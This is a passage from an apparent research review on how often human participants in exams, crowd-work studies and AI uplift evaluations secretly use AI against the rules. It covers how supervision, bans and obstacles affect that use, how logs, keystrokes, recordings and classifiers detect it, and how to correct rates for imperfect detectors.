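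A higher unsupervised score does not prove cheating. Steger and colleagues suggested that people may be less anxious when nobody is watching. Many of the comparisons also used different groups of students without assigning them at random. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which average exam scores in two online courses were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after webcam supervision was introduced. The study covered 648 students and the courses had otherwise changed very little, so it is fairly good evidence, but the cohorts may have differed.

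Testing the same people in both settings avoids that problem. Chan and Ahn (2023) did this with about 2,000 students in 18 courses that had moved online. Students' unsupervised and supervised scores had a correlation of 0.59, from which the researchers concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. But a correlation is a poor measure of cheating because it depends on how students rank rather than how high they score, so it would not fall if every student gained ten points by cheating. Newton (2023) made a related criticism, noting that unsupervised scores in the same data were 0.4 standard deviations higher overall and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions.

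Supervision may occasionally increase cheating. A review by Scherrer and colleagues cites randomised experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2024), in which Chinese university students cheated more often with a supervisor present than without one. Reminding them about academic integrity beforehand reduced cheating in both conditions. The increase under supervision is an outlier among the studies in the review, but it is a reason to keep giving participants clear instructions even when they are supervised.

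### Evidence from the years since ChatGPT

Older comparisons measure what people could gain from notes, friends and search engines. People can now use chatbots too, so the benefit of supervision has probably grown.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of a change. It compares the time students spent on maths word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, with the time they spent on problems based on graphs, which are harder to give to one. In unsupervised assessments after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 1.11% per quarter relative to graph problems, reaching 11.6% in total. Supervised assessments showed no such change. A general loss of motivation would not explain a fall confined to the problems a chatbot could handle and the settings where students could use one.

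The average could fall this much without most students using AI. If a chatbot cut the time for a problem to a third, using it on about 11% of attempts would be enough. Students had unrestricted access to AI in the unsupervised setting, so the figures measure how supervision affects AI use, not how often people break a rule.

Exam results support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a compulsory university course, with 1,066 students over five years, that switched from a take-home exam where AI was allowed to a supervised exam in person. The failure rate was between 2.1% and 5.7% from 2021 to 2024 and rose to 18.4% in 2025. The content and the examiner stayed the same, but other things changed along with the format. The low failure rates also began before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot be the only help that students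 lost.

*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* examines a recent class suspected of using AI. The correlation between students' supervised and unsupervised scores was only 0.06, compared with 0.58 in earlier studies that tested the same people twice. Widespread chatbot use could explain the low correlation, since it lets weak students score as well as strong ones, but an easy unsupervised exam on which nearly everyone did well could also explain it. A single class with a suspicious pattern is also not a representative sample of classes.

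Scherrer and colleagues ran their own experiment in 2025, under conditions closer to an AI evaluation. They recruited 226 people in Germany through Prolific, an online research platform, and paid each a fixed £25.84 for an intelligence test that took about two and a half hours. Of those who agreed to a webcam, 74 were filmed and 75 were not. Another 77 had refused to be filmed. Supervision had no significant overall effect on scores. On a task that required many original ideas, which a chatbot can produce easily, the filmed participants did better than those who had refused the camera.

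The recordings showed 4% of the filmed participants cheating, mostly by taking notes or photographing the screen. This rate is low, but the webcams filmed participants' faces and surroundings, and the researchers did not record their screens, so they would have missed the most obvious use of AI, a chatbot in another browser tab. They also watched most of the footage at eight times normal speed without sound. The fixed fee may have discouraged cheating more than the camera did, because participants had little to gain from a better score.

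### What close supervision costs

The most obvious cost is money. The 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues averaged 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. Their hourly rate is not public, but at $20 an hour their wages would total roughly $450,000, not counting the laboratory, staff and equipment. Scherrer and colleagues paid their 226 participants less than £6,000 in total.

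Because of this expense, supervised studies tend to be small and local. Hong and colleagues could recruit only people near Boston who were free for half of every weekday for eight weeks, and 81% of them were undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes recruited from one selective college. Recruiting is harder still for human baselines that need rare specialists, who may live far apart and are unlikely to travel for a test.

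Supervised studies can be very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, in which ten employees without laboratory experience were given a three-day biology task. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. The researchers kept participants apart and observed them directly, which is about as close as supervision can get. Four of the five participants with ChatGPT and three of the five without it completed the task within two attempts, but the groups were far too small to establish a difference.

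The observers also affected the outcome. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help so that everyone would get through as much of the task as possible. In terms of compliance, this made the supervisor another source of outside help. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that the control group's fairly high success rate is therefore not a true measure of what novices can do alone. They recommend setting clear rules in advance for when observers may step in.

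Being watched can change behaviour even if the observers stay silent. If supervision makes people anxious, experts in a human baseline study may score below their real ability, which makes the AI system look stronger. Cheating raises scores, so an unsupervised baseline can be too high and a supervised one too low. Supervision distorts the results of an uplift study less, because participants in both arms work under the same conditions and much of the effect cancels out.

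The controlled setting can also change how people use AI when they are allowed to. In the essay experiment, access to AI did not shorten the time students spent learning. Contractor and Reyes think this is because students had little else to do in the room. At home, many students would have used AI to finish early and might have learned less.

Hong and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in limiting when participants could use AI. Their treatment arm could use the study's LLMs only during sessions, whereas a real novice would presumably keep asking a chatbot questions after leaving the laboratory. Restricting both arms to the same hours kept the comparison fair, but the trial therefore tested a weaker form of AI help than people ordinarily have.

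## How often remote participants use AI, and how far instructions and obstacles reduce it

Supervision like that in the Boston laboratory trial costs too much for most studies, so researchers often recruit people online and rely on instructions not to use AI. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from crowd work, in which people do short paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Some of these studies never told participants to avoid AI, so the rates of use they report may differ a lot from the rates when AI is forbidden.

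### Two estimates from the summer of 2023

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early estimate. Around 1 June 2023, 44 Mechanical Turk workers wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts, at $1 for about 100 words. The researchers trained a classifier on older human summaries and ChatGPT summaries, then ran it on the new ones. It marked 21 of the 46 (46%) as AI-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at 98%. The paper's range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds. With only 46 summaries, the confidence intervals run from 20% to 61%.

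A month later, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same kind of task to 168 people on Prolific for £9 an hour. Three ways of combining the classifier's results gave estimates of AI use between 33% and 35%.

Neither study mentioned AI in its instructions, and both used a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Other things being equal, AI use should be lower in a study that bans it.

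### The prevention experiment

On 23 July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested how much requests and obstacles reduce AI use. They randomly split 720 Prolific workers, paid £10 an hour, into nine arms of about 80, combining three forms of request with three levels of obstacle. Some participants received no request about AI. Others were asked indirectly, through a request for the "best human generated responses possible" in their own words. The rest were told directly not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. The researchers either added no obstacle, showed the abstract as an image so that nobody could copy its text, or disabled copy-paste altogether. The table gives the classifier's estimate of AI use in each arm.

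| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as image | Copy-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

AI use fell by nearly half only when a direct request was combined with an obstacle. A direct request alone lowered it from 27.6% to 24.0%, and disabling copy-paste alone lowered it to 24.1%. With 80 people per arm, these estimates have margins of roughly five or six percentage points either way, so averages across arms are a better guide. On average, the direct request reduced AI use by 5.8 points, the image by 7.6 and the copy-paste block by 7.0, all statistically significant. The indirect request reduced it by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The effects of requests and obstacles seem to add up, since the researchers found no significant interaction between them.

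After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had used AI and promised to pay them whatever they answered. Among participants who faced no obstacle, 15.8% of those who had received no request admitted using AI, against 3.0% of those who had received the direct request not to. The classifier's estimate of AI use hardly differed between these two groups, although the self-reports alone would suggest that the request had cut it by four-fifths. Many participants probably ignored the request and then denied using AI. However, these percentages represent only about twelve people and two people, and admissions were higher (9.1%) in the arm that combined the direct request with disabled copy-paste. Across the experiment, strict behavioural checks identified 31 people who had finished implausibly fast or pasted text containing traces of ChatGPT's website, and only 11 of them admitted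 using AI.

Researchers should be wary of Prolific's claim that clear reminders can cut AI-assisted responses by more than 60%. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, repeats the claim but gives no method for it. By the classifier's estimates, the direct request cut AI use by about a quarter on average.

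### Why obstacles work, and why they age

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the version of the experiment published in 2025, reports that people who admitted using AI finished 21.9% faster than the rest. In the arms with obstacles, AI users saved no significant amount of time. This suggests that obstacles deter people mainly by making the shortcut slower. If so, they will deter fewer people on tasks where AI saves hours, because retyping a paragraph takes little time compared with an afternoon of programming.

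The obstacles were also designed for the chatbots of 2023. Current chatbots can read a screenshot or a photograph, so showing the text as an image now delays a cheater by only a few seconds. Disabling copy-paste still forces participants to retype the answer, but it also prevents researchers from recording pasted text, one of the easiest signs of AI use to detect.

Later studies have added restrictions. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants wrote stories in full-screen mode, and the software ended any session that reached six warnings. The group working without AI could not paste anything. The researchers concede that someone could still use AI on another device and type out the story with convincing pauses.

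*When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) found that Prolific participants used ChatGPT less when a human would assess their work than when an AI would. Telling participants that a person will read their answers takes little effort, provided it is true, and many evaluations already use human graders for open-ended questions.

### What a ban does to honest participants

Preventing AI use can make the answers worse because the AI's answers were better, but a human baseline is supposed to exclude that help. In the 2023 experiment, the summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the abstracts, and those it marked as human kept 31.2%.

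A second, more troubling drawback is that the direct request lowered keyword retention by 5.8% (p = 0.003), with a similar result among summaries that the classifier marked as human. The request therefore seems to have led people who obeyed it to write worse summaries. The researchers suspect that these participants became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract, even though that was a good way to do the task. The indirect request and the obstacles had no significant effect on quality.

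The same could happen in an uplift study. A control participant who has read a stern warning about monitoring might avoid copying a useful passage from a permitted website in case it looks suspicious. That would lower the control arm's scores and inflate the measured uplift, which contamination usually reduces. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in an AI evaluation, but including a list of permitted activities next to the ban is a simple precaution.

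### Programmers who ignored a ban

The pilot studies in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) were much more like most AI evaluations than summarizing medical abstracts is. Shen and Tamkin recruited crowd workers who programmed in Python at least once a week and asked them to complete coding tasks with a library they had never used. One group had an AI assistant for the tasks, and the other had to work without AI. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without being allowed to use AI.

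| Pilot | Platform | Participants | Precautions | AI use in the no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 39 | Ban | 35% |
| B | First | 107 | Ban with stricter warnings | About 25% |
| C | Second | 20 | Ban and screen recording | None seen |
| D | Second | 20 | Ban and screen recording | None seen |

Shen and Tamkin identified most of this AI use from the coding platform's records, which showed people copying the instructions and pasting in code. Some participants also admitted it. Anyone who photographed the task and retyped a chatbot's answer would have gone undetected, so the true rates on the first platform may have been higher.

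The stricter warnings may have had no effect. If half of each pilot's participants were in the no-AI group, the rates amount to about 7 people in 20 and 13 in 53, and a difference of that size could well be chance. The improvement after pilot B is too large to attribute to chance. If a quarter of people on the second platform had also cheated visibly, the probability of seeing none among 20 controls would be about 0.3%.

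The cause of the improvement is less clear, because Shen and Tamkin introduced screen recording and changed the pool of workers at the same time. The first platform did not allow recording, so they moved to one that did. The new participants may have been more honest, or they may have followed the rules because someone would watch the recording. Some may have used AI on a phone instead, which the recording would not show.

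The main study used the second platform and had 26 people in each group. Participants received a flat $150 for about an hour's work, and the researchers watched the recordings of all but one. The group with AI scored significantly lower on the quiz. If the study had stayed on the first platform, perhaps a quarter of the control group would also have used AI for the coding and presumably learned less, making the harm to learning look smaller than it was. The pilots revealed this problem in time for the researchers to fix it.

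### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

One of the highest recent figures comes from Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), who write in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that they saw evidently AI-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions in their laboratory's studies. The only study they describe in detail is a pilot on Prolific, where 45% is the share of participants who copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of those answers were obviously a chatbot's, but people also copy and paste for other reasons. In the July 2023 study on Prolific, the classifier marked only 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text as AI-written. If that proportion held in the pilot, about a quarter of its participants would have pasted AI text.

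For their main study of about 1,000 people, Rilla and colleagues disabled copy-paste and added several tests for bots. 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% gave an answer that appeared only in text invisible to humans. The researchers still received identical nonsensical responses from a few people who had passed every check. The contrast with the pilot is encouraging but weak evidence for the safeguards, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and counting paste attempts would miss anyone who typed in answers from a phone.

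*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* provides a better-documented figure, from three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. The researchers logged keystrokes and checked by hand whether each flagged participant could have typed the answer. About 9% submitted text that apparently came from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter them. These participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a control arm gained that much, its average would rise by about 0.14 standard deviations.

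Self-reported AI use is higher. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of their respondents had used language models to help with open-ended survey questions, but this figure covers surveys in general and is weak evidence of how often they did so in any one study. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a quarter of the study's roughly 800 Prolific users used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. Those who never used it often described it as cheating, which suggests that many people would obey a ban without any enforcement.

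Suspected AI use differs most between platforms. In a series of surveys with 250 participants, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found rates ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy-paste reduced it, but did not necessarily improve the data. Celebi, Exley and colleagues, in *Mission Possible*, compared online participants with people in a laboratory and with AI agents, and found high-quality data on only some platforms. According to WULab's summary, data from Prolific looked comparable to laboratory data, while the large majority of Mechanical Turk responses suggested AI assistance.

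The checks used to compare Prolific and Mechanical Turk can suggest that a participant used AI, but can't prove it. The *data quality hub*, a companion website to *Mission Possible*, lists these checks. They include whether a participant typed the answer by hand, whether the commercial detector Pangram rated it as probably human, and whether the participant could type four numbers shown in a video. Someone who drafts an answer in a word processor and pastes it in fails the typing check even if they didn't use AI. Still, the gap between the two platforms is so wide that false alarms are unlikely to explain all of it.

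### AI agents that complete whole studies

An AI agent can operate a browser, read the questions and fill in the answers unattended. The review *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Researchers disagree about how many participants use them.

The more reassuring of two recent studies, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% on every other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. They did badly on the study's measures, while three chatbots that the researchers ran on the survey did better than humans on nearly all of them.

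Prolific funded that study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector made no errors on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 by humans, but Prolific has not let outside researchers examine it. Political scientist Sean Westwood, who showed in 2025 that agents could infiltrate surveys, declined to join the project and objected to both Prolific's role and the lack of outside access to the detector. The sample consisted of people with high approval ratings, so it may make the platforms look better than they are. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, also co-authored the 2023 prevention experiment.

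*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that, on seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to separate humans from AI agents, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the difference may be due to carelessness, since a person rushing through a survey at home could fail a test that an attentive volunteer in a laboratory would pass. But carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 2.4% and 41%.

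Both studies found large differences between platforms and low rates on the best ones, and Xu and Malkin found no participants using browser agents. For now, participants who consult chatbots are probably a bigger problem on good platforms than agents working alone. That could change quickly, and Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

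### Why the rates vary

| Study | Participants and task | Instructions about AI | Measure | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | None | Text classifier | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, early July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | None | Text classifier | 33–35% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, late July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | Direct ban plus an obstacle | Text classifier | 16% |
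| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, mid-2025 | Prolific, three studies | Deterrence measures | Keystrokes, checked by hand | About 9% |
| Shen and Tamkin, pilots A and B, published 2026 | Unnamed platform, programming | Ban | Copying and pasting, confessions | 35% and 25% |
| Xu and Malkin, published 2026 | Prolific and Mechanical Turk, surveys | Varied | Features of the responses | Under 10% to over 80% |

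Some of this variation comes from how AI use is measured. In the arm of the prevention experiment with no request and no obstacle, estimates of AI use among the same participants were 27.6% from the classifier, 15.8% from self-reports and 10.9% from the strict behavioural checks. Researchers who have no systematic measure may miss much of it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated responses. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% did, which may mean that less experienced researchers had failed to notice them.

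Participants' use of AI depends on the task, because people turn to it where it helps. The Prolific-funded study found signs that people used it mainly on open-ended or difficult questions. Many of the AI users in the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero said they turned to it when instructions were unclear, so clearer questions might prevent some AI use that a stricter ban would not.

Platforms differ in whom they admit and what they check, but their reputations may become outdated. Mechanical Turk and Prolific had similar rates of AI use on the same task in the summer of 2023, but by 2026 Xu and Malkin found very different rates on the two platforms.

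Estimates of AI use on Prolific fell from about a third in 2023 to 9% in 2025. This does not show that participants have become more honest, because the later studies tried to deter AI use, set different tasks and counted only text that the participant had not typed. In the prevention experiment, people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were 18.7 percentage points more likely to use it for the task, so rates should rise as more people rely on chatbots.

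### Why these rates do not transfer to expert baselines

The share of experts who cheat in a human baseline study may well be lower than figures such as 9% or 30%. Crowd workers are mostly anonymous and earn more by working faster. Zulkey reports that 40% of the people in the survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero had completed at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. An expert recruited by name has a reputation to protect and may care about the result.

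But experts may still use AI when they are told not to. The participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots programmed regularly, and in the two pilots on the first platform, about 25% and 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. They had all tried AI coding assistants before, as most experts in technical fields now have. An expert test also lasts for hours, so participants have far more time to give in to temptation than they do when writing a 100-word summary.

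The share of people who use AI can also differ from the share of answers it affects. The two were about the same in the 2023 studies because almost everyone wrote a single summary. But if 30% of experts each consult a chatbot on 2 questions out of 20, AI affects only 3% of the answers and can raise the baseline by at most three percentage points. If the same 30% use it on every question, the baseline could rise by up to 30 points.

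Consulting a model helps an expert more when the model is better than the expert at that question. In 2023 a chatbot could summarise an abstract well but would often have misled a specialist. Today's models outperform specialists on many tests, so the same rate of cheating can distort an expert baseline much more than in 2023.

The methods behind these rates depend on written text, but many expert tests ask for a letter or a number. A classifier can't detect AI use from such an answer, and entering it takes one keystroke whether or not the expert had help. A small pilot with the same test, the same kind of expert and a screen recording would be a better guide to AI use than any rate from crowd work.

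## What logs, behavioural traces and confessions can detect

The sensitivity of a method for detecting AI use is the share of rule-breakers it flags, and its specificity is the share of rule-keepers it doesn't flag. Researchers seldom know either rate, because they would need to know who cheated. They can at least work out which kinds of cheating the method could never detect.

### What each method records

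| Method | What researchers record | What looks suspicious | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the supplied AI tool | Prompts and replies in the study's own chatbot | Use at a stage when the rules forbid it | Every other AI tool |
| Page exits | When a participant leaves the study's page | Many exits, or an exit just before a long answer appears | What the participant looked at, and any second device |
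| Keystrokes and pasting | Timing of key presses, corrections, pasted text | Long pasted passages, or typing that looks like copying | AI help with an answer that takes one keystroke |
| Timed snapshots | The contents of the answer box at fixed intervals | Many new words between two snapshots | AI text that a participant types in gradually |
| Screen recording | Everything on the study computer's screen | A chatbot, an AI summary or text of unexplained origin | Phones, paper and other people |
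| Text classifier | The wording of the answer | Wording that resembles a chatbot's | AI help with multiple-choice answers, or with ideas that the participant puts in their own words |

The supplied tool's log is usually the most detailed of these records, but it is of little use for detecting contamination. It shows whether someone in the treatment arm opened the study's chatbot, but not whether they used another one, and control participants normally have no supplied chatbot to log.

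Page exits are easy to record but hard to interpret. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who switched tabs at least as many times as the survey had open-ended questions. The rule agreed with their main test, which combined copying and pasting with confessions, for 79.9% of participants. A rule that flagged no one would have agreed for 77%, because the main test flagged only 46 of the 199 participants. Rilla and colleagues warn that recording which pages participants switch to may break legal or institutional rules, so researchers may know that someone left but not where they went.

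Pasting is more informative if researchers ignore isolated cases. In the same surveys, 30.7% of participants copied or pasted at least once. Xu and Malkin flagged people only if they had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or had pasted at least once for every open-ended question. Two people who read the answers without seeing the flags broadly agreed with them, but cleared 11 flagged participants and suspected six others.

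Completion time is a poor signal of AI use. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2023 experiment with medical abstracts, people who admitted using AI finished faster than the rest.

Keystroke timing can sometimes expose help from a second device. The Duolingo English Test, which people take at home, uses a model to detect copy-typing (transcribing a text rather than composing it) from how long test takers hold each key and how long they pause between keys. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, estimate that the model wrongly flags about 1% of honest test takers at the threshold they used. This method could flag a participant who retypes an answer from a phone without leaving the study page, but it needs a fairly long typed answer.

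Behavioural traces can also reveal AI help in some tasks that involve no text. King, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting AI Assistance in Abstract Complex Tasks*, used data from 398 Mechanical Turk workers who turned two on-screen dials to find the best combined setting, sometimes alone and sometimes with an AI helper. Neural networks given only the path of each search distinguished assisted from unassisted attempts much better than chance. The researchers could train these networks because they knew which attempts had AI help. To detect forbidden help this way, a study would need similar labelled examples from its own task and a record of the steps that led to each answer.

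Participants who know how a study records them may also find ways around the recording, so a clean record is never proof of compliance.

### Cheating that screen recordings missed

Screen recordings capture far more than a log of page exits because they show reviewers what the participant opened, but they take a long time to check. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, required recordings from university students who took a short course in Python or game theory, most of them remotely. Some students could use GPT-4o while they studied, others had no LLM, and nobody could use AI in the final exam. Reviewers checked every recording for outside resources. Sessions averaged about 100 minutes, so the 346 participants who passed this audit produced roughly 580 hours of footage.

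As another check for cheating, Yi and colleagues searched the Python answers for syntax that the course had not taught, that the student's recorded chats had not introduced and that did not fit the student's reported programming experience. Eleven of the 92 Python participants who had made a real attempt at the exam (12%) used such syntax systematically, although their recordings had shown no sign of cheating. The researchers removed these eleven from the analysis.

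Some of the 11 may not have had help, since a student who hid some knowledge of Python to qualify for the study would have produced the same pattern. But many of them could plausibly have used a phone or asked another person, and the pay gave them a reason to do so. Students received a base payment of 150 RMB, plus 200 RMB if they were in the top 10% for score and speed, or 100 RMB if they were in the next 20%.

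The researchers could not run this check on the game theory course because its students filled in blanks rather than writing code. All 237 game theory students in the final sample had passed the recording audit, but some may still have cheated, since the 11 suspected cheats in Python had passed it too. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's later programming pilots may also have cheated despite their clean recordings.

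The study's software also saved each student's answer every five seconds if it had changed. Such frequent snapshots can show whether an answer grew word by word or appeared all at once, but they show less when each answer is a single number.

### How an experiment in Argentina arrived at 13%

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, give an unusually full account of how they looked for cheating in a control arm. Between September and November 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, took part online using personal computers. Each received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report with text, a table and a figure, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The study page included an assistant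 based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the 562 people in the treatment arm, but not for the 612 in the control arm.

Participants had a strong incentive to cheat. Depending on their performance, they could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in supermarket gift cards. That was more than 15 hours' pay at Argentina's minimum wage, for an experiment that took 21 minutes on average. Nobody supervised them. The instructions included two warnings not to consult outside sources or other people, and anyone who left the page saw a reminder that this was against the rules.

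During the task, 31% of the control arm and 19% of the treatment arm left the page. The treatment arm had less reason to look for an AI assistant because they already had one. If roughly 19% of people leave for reasons unrelated to AI, such as checking a message, then about 12% of the control arm left to get help from AI. This is only a rough estimate, since some treated participants may have left to use a better model, and some control participants may have left to use an ordinary search engine.

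The researchers then examined the control participants who had left. The software had saved a copy of each reply every minute. Two kinds of evidence counted against a participant.

- **Direct evidence.** The reply or one of its earlier versions contained emojis, bullet-point formatting or fragments of a conversation with a chatbot. This applied to 6% of the control arm.
- **A sudden jump in length.** The reply grew by more than 75 words between one snapshot and the next. This added another 7%.

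Together these checks flagged 13% of the control arm, or about 80 people. The rate was 15% among participants with more education and 11% among those with less.

Cruces and colleagues took the 75-word threshold from the treatment arm, where they knew who had used the supplied assistant. The median largest jump was 198 words among people who used the assistant and 28 among those who did not. A quarter of the users had no jump above 75 words, so the threshold misses them by design.

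The two kinds of evidence agreed fairly well. Jumps alone would have flagged 12% of the control arm, so most people with direct evidence against them also had a large jump. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both checks work best on people who pasted in a chatbot's text.

The 13% figure is probably too low. Only people who left the page could be flagged, so a participant who photographed the task with a phone and typed in the chatbot's answer would have counted as honest. Someone who read a chatbot's answer in another tab and wrote their own version would usually have gone undetected too. The threshold was also based on known AI users who had permission to use it. Between 60% and 70% of them submitted the assistant's text in full, which people breaking a rule might avoid.

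Some of the flagged participants may have been innocent. Many people use bullet points in business emails, and someone who leaves the page to draft a reply in a word processor can paste in 75 words at once. False alarms were probably less common than missed cheating, but the experiment cannot show how common either was.

The researchers kept all participants in their original groups for the main results, so hidden AI use in the control group probably made the measured benefit of AI too small.

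### Correcting for an imperfect detector

If researchers can put plausible numbers on a detector's errors, they can estimate the true rate of cheating from the flagged rate. The people it flags are a mixture of cheaters it caught and honest people it wrongly accused:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

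Suppose the checks in the Argentine experiment had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Sensitivity would be 60% if a fifth of the cheaters used a phone and went undetected, and the checks caught three-quarters of the rest. The estimated true rate is then (0.13 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.58, or about 19%.

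In a control arm of 612, that would mean about 116 people cheated, and the checks flagged 70 of them and missed 46. The checks would also have flagged 10 of the 496 honest participants, so one in eight of the people flagged would be innocent.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows the estimated true rate when a detector flags 13% of participants.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 98% |
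|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 40% | 10% | 23% | 29% |
| Sensitivity 60% | 6% | 15% | 19% |
| Sensitivity 75% | 5% | 11% | 15% |

Small changes in the assumed specificity greatly change the estimated cheating rate because most participants are honest. At a specificity of 87%, false alarms would account for the entire 13% flagged rate, and the estimated true rate would be zero. Any lower specificity gives a negative estimate, which means the assumed specificity is wrong or chance has distorted the flagged rate.

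The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 612 people, a flagged rate of 13% has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.58 widens that to 4.6 points, so the corrected estimate runs from about 14% to 24% even if the assumed sensitivity and specificity are right. A control arm of 50 people would give a range too wide to be of much use.

Researchers can measure a detector's error rates, instead of assuming them, by testing it on people whose AI use they know. Xu and Malkin tried this in a pilot that randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use an LLM or not. Unlike many online participants, the students did not browse other websites during the survey. Some also left the chatbot's long answers uncut, which made their AI use easy to spot. A detector tuned on such volunteers would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer cheaters in testing than in a real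 study.

The formula estimates how many people cheated but not which ones. Researchers who want to exclude individuals have to decide each case, and they often leave that to a human reviewer.

### How well people review alerts

Duolingo acts on a copy-typing alert only after a proctor has watched the video of the test and looked for other evidence of cheating. Belzak and colleagues, who work for the company, tested this safeguard by attaching fake alerts to 170 past tests and mixing them into the proctors' normal work. The model had originally raised no alert on these tests, and proctors had found no misconduct. The proctors did not know about the experiment, and the test takers kept their certified scores.

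The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. In the other half, they upheld an accusation that had nothing behind it.

Duolingo then changed its guidelines. The old ones listed irregular typing as a sign of copy-typing, so a proctor could confirm an alert about someone's typing by citing that same typing. The new ones replaced this sign with the presence of an outside resource and told proctors to uphold an alert only if the video showed something suspicious. In a second experiment with another 170 tests, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

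Along with this improvement, however, the rate at which proctors rejected genuine alerts from the model rose from 9% to 13%. Some of the rejected alerts may have been false alarms, so these rates are upper limits on how many real cases the proctors dismissed. The two experiments also took place about five months apart and used different tests, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the change.

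Human review therefore changes both error rates. Suppose a model alone catches 60% of copy-typers and wrongly flags 1% of honest people. With reviewers who behave like Duolingo's under the new guidelines, about 0.3% of honest people would still be accused, but the share of copy-typers caught could fall to 52%. The correction should use the combined error rates of the model and reviewers.

The proctors' error rates varied with the test takers' nationality. In the first experiment, they rejected 68% of fake alerts against American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% of those against Indian test takers and 18% of those against Chinese test takers. In the second, they rejected 87%, 58% and 71%, respectively. Each group contained between 15 and 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap for Chinese test takers in the first experiment is too large to attribute to chance.

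AI evaluations could have a similar problem if reviewers know how well a participant scored. They might mistake an ordinary pause for cheating when a novice does surprisingly well. Excluding such novices from the control arm would lower its average and inflate the measured uplift. Hiding scores from reviewers is an easy precaution, and planting a few false alerts would show how often reviewers accuse honest people.

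### What participants admit

An exit survey can cover what participants did at home in the evenings, whether they used their phones and whether friends helped them, which a log cannot. But it counts only the people who admit breaking a rule, so the four admissions in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are a minimum.

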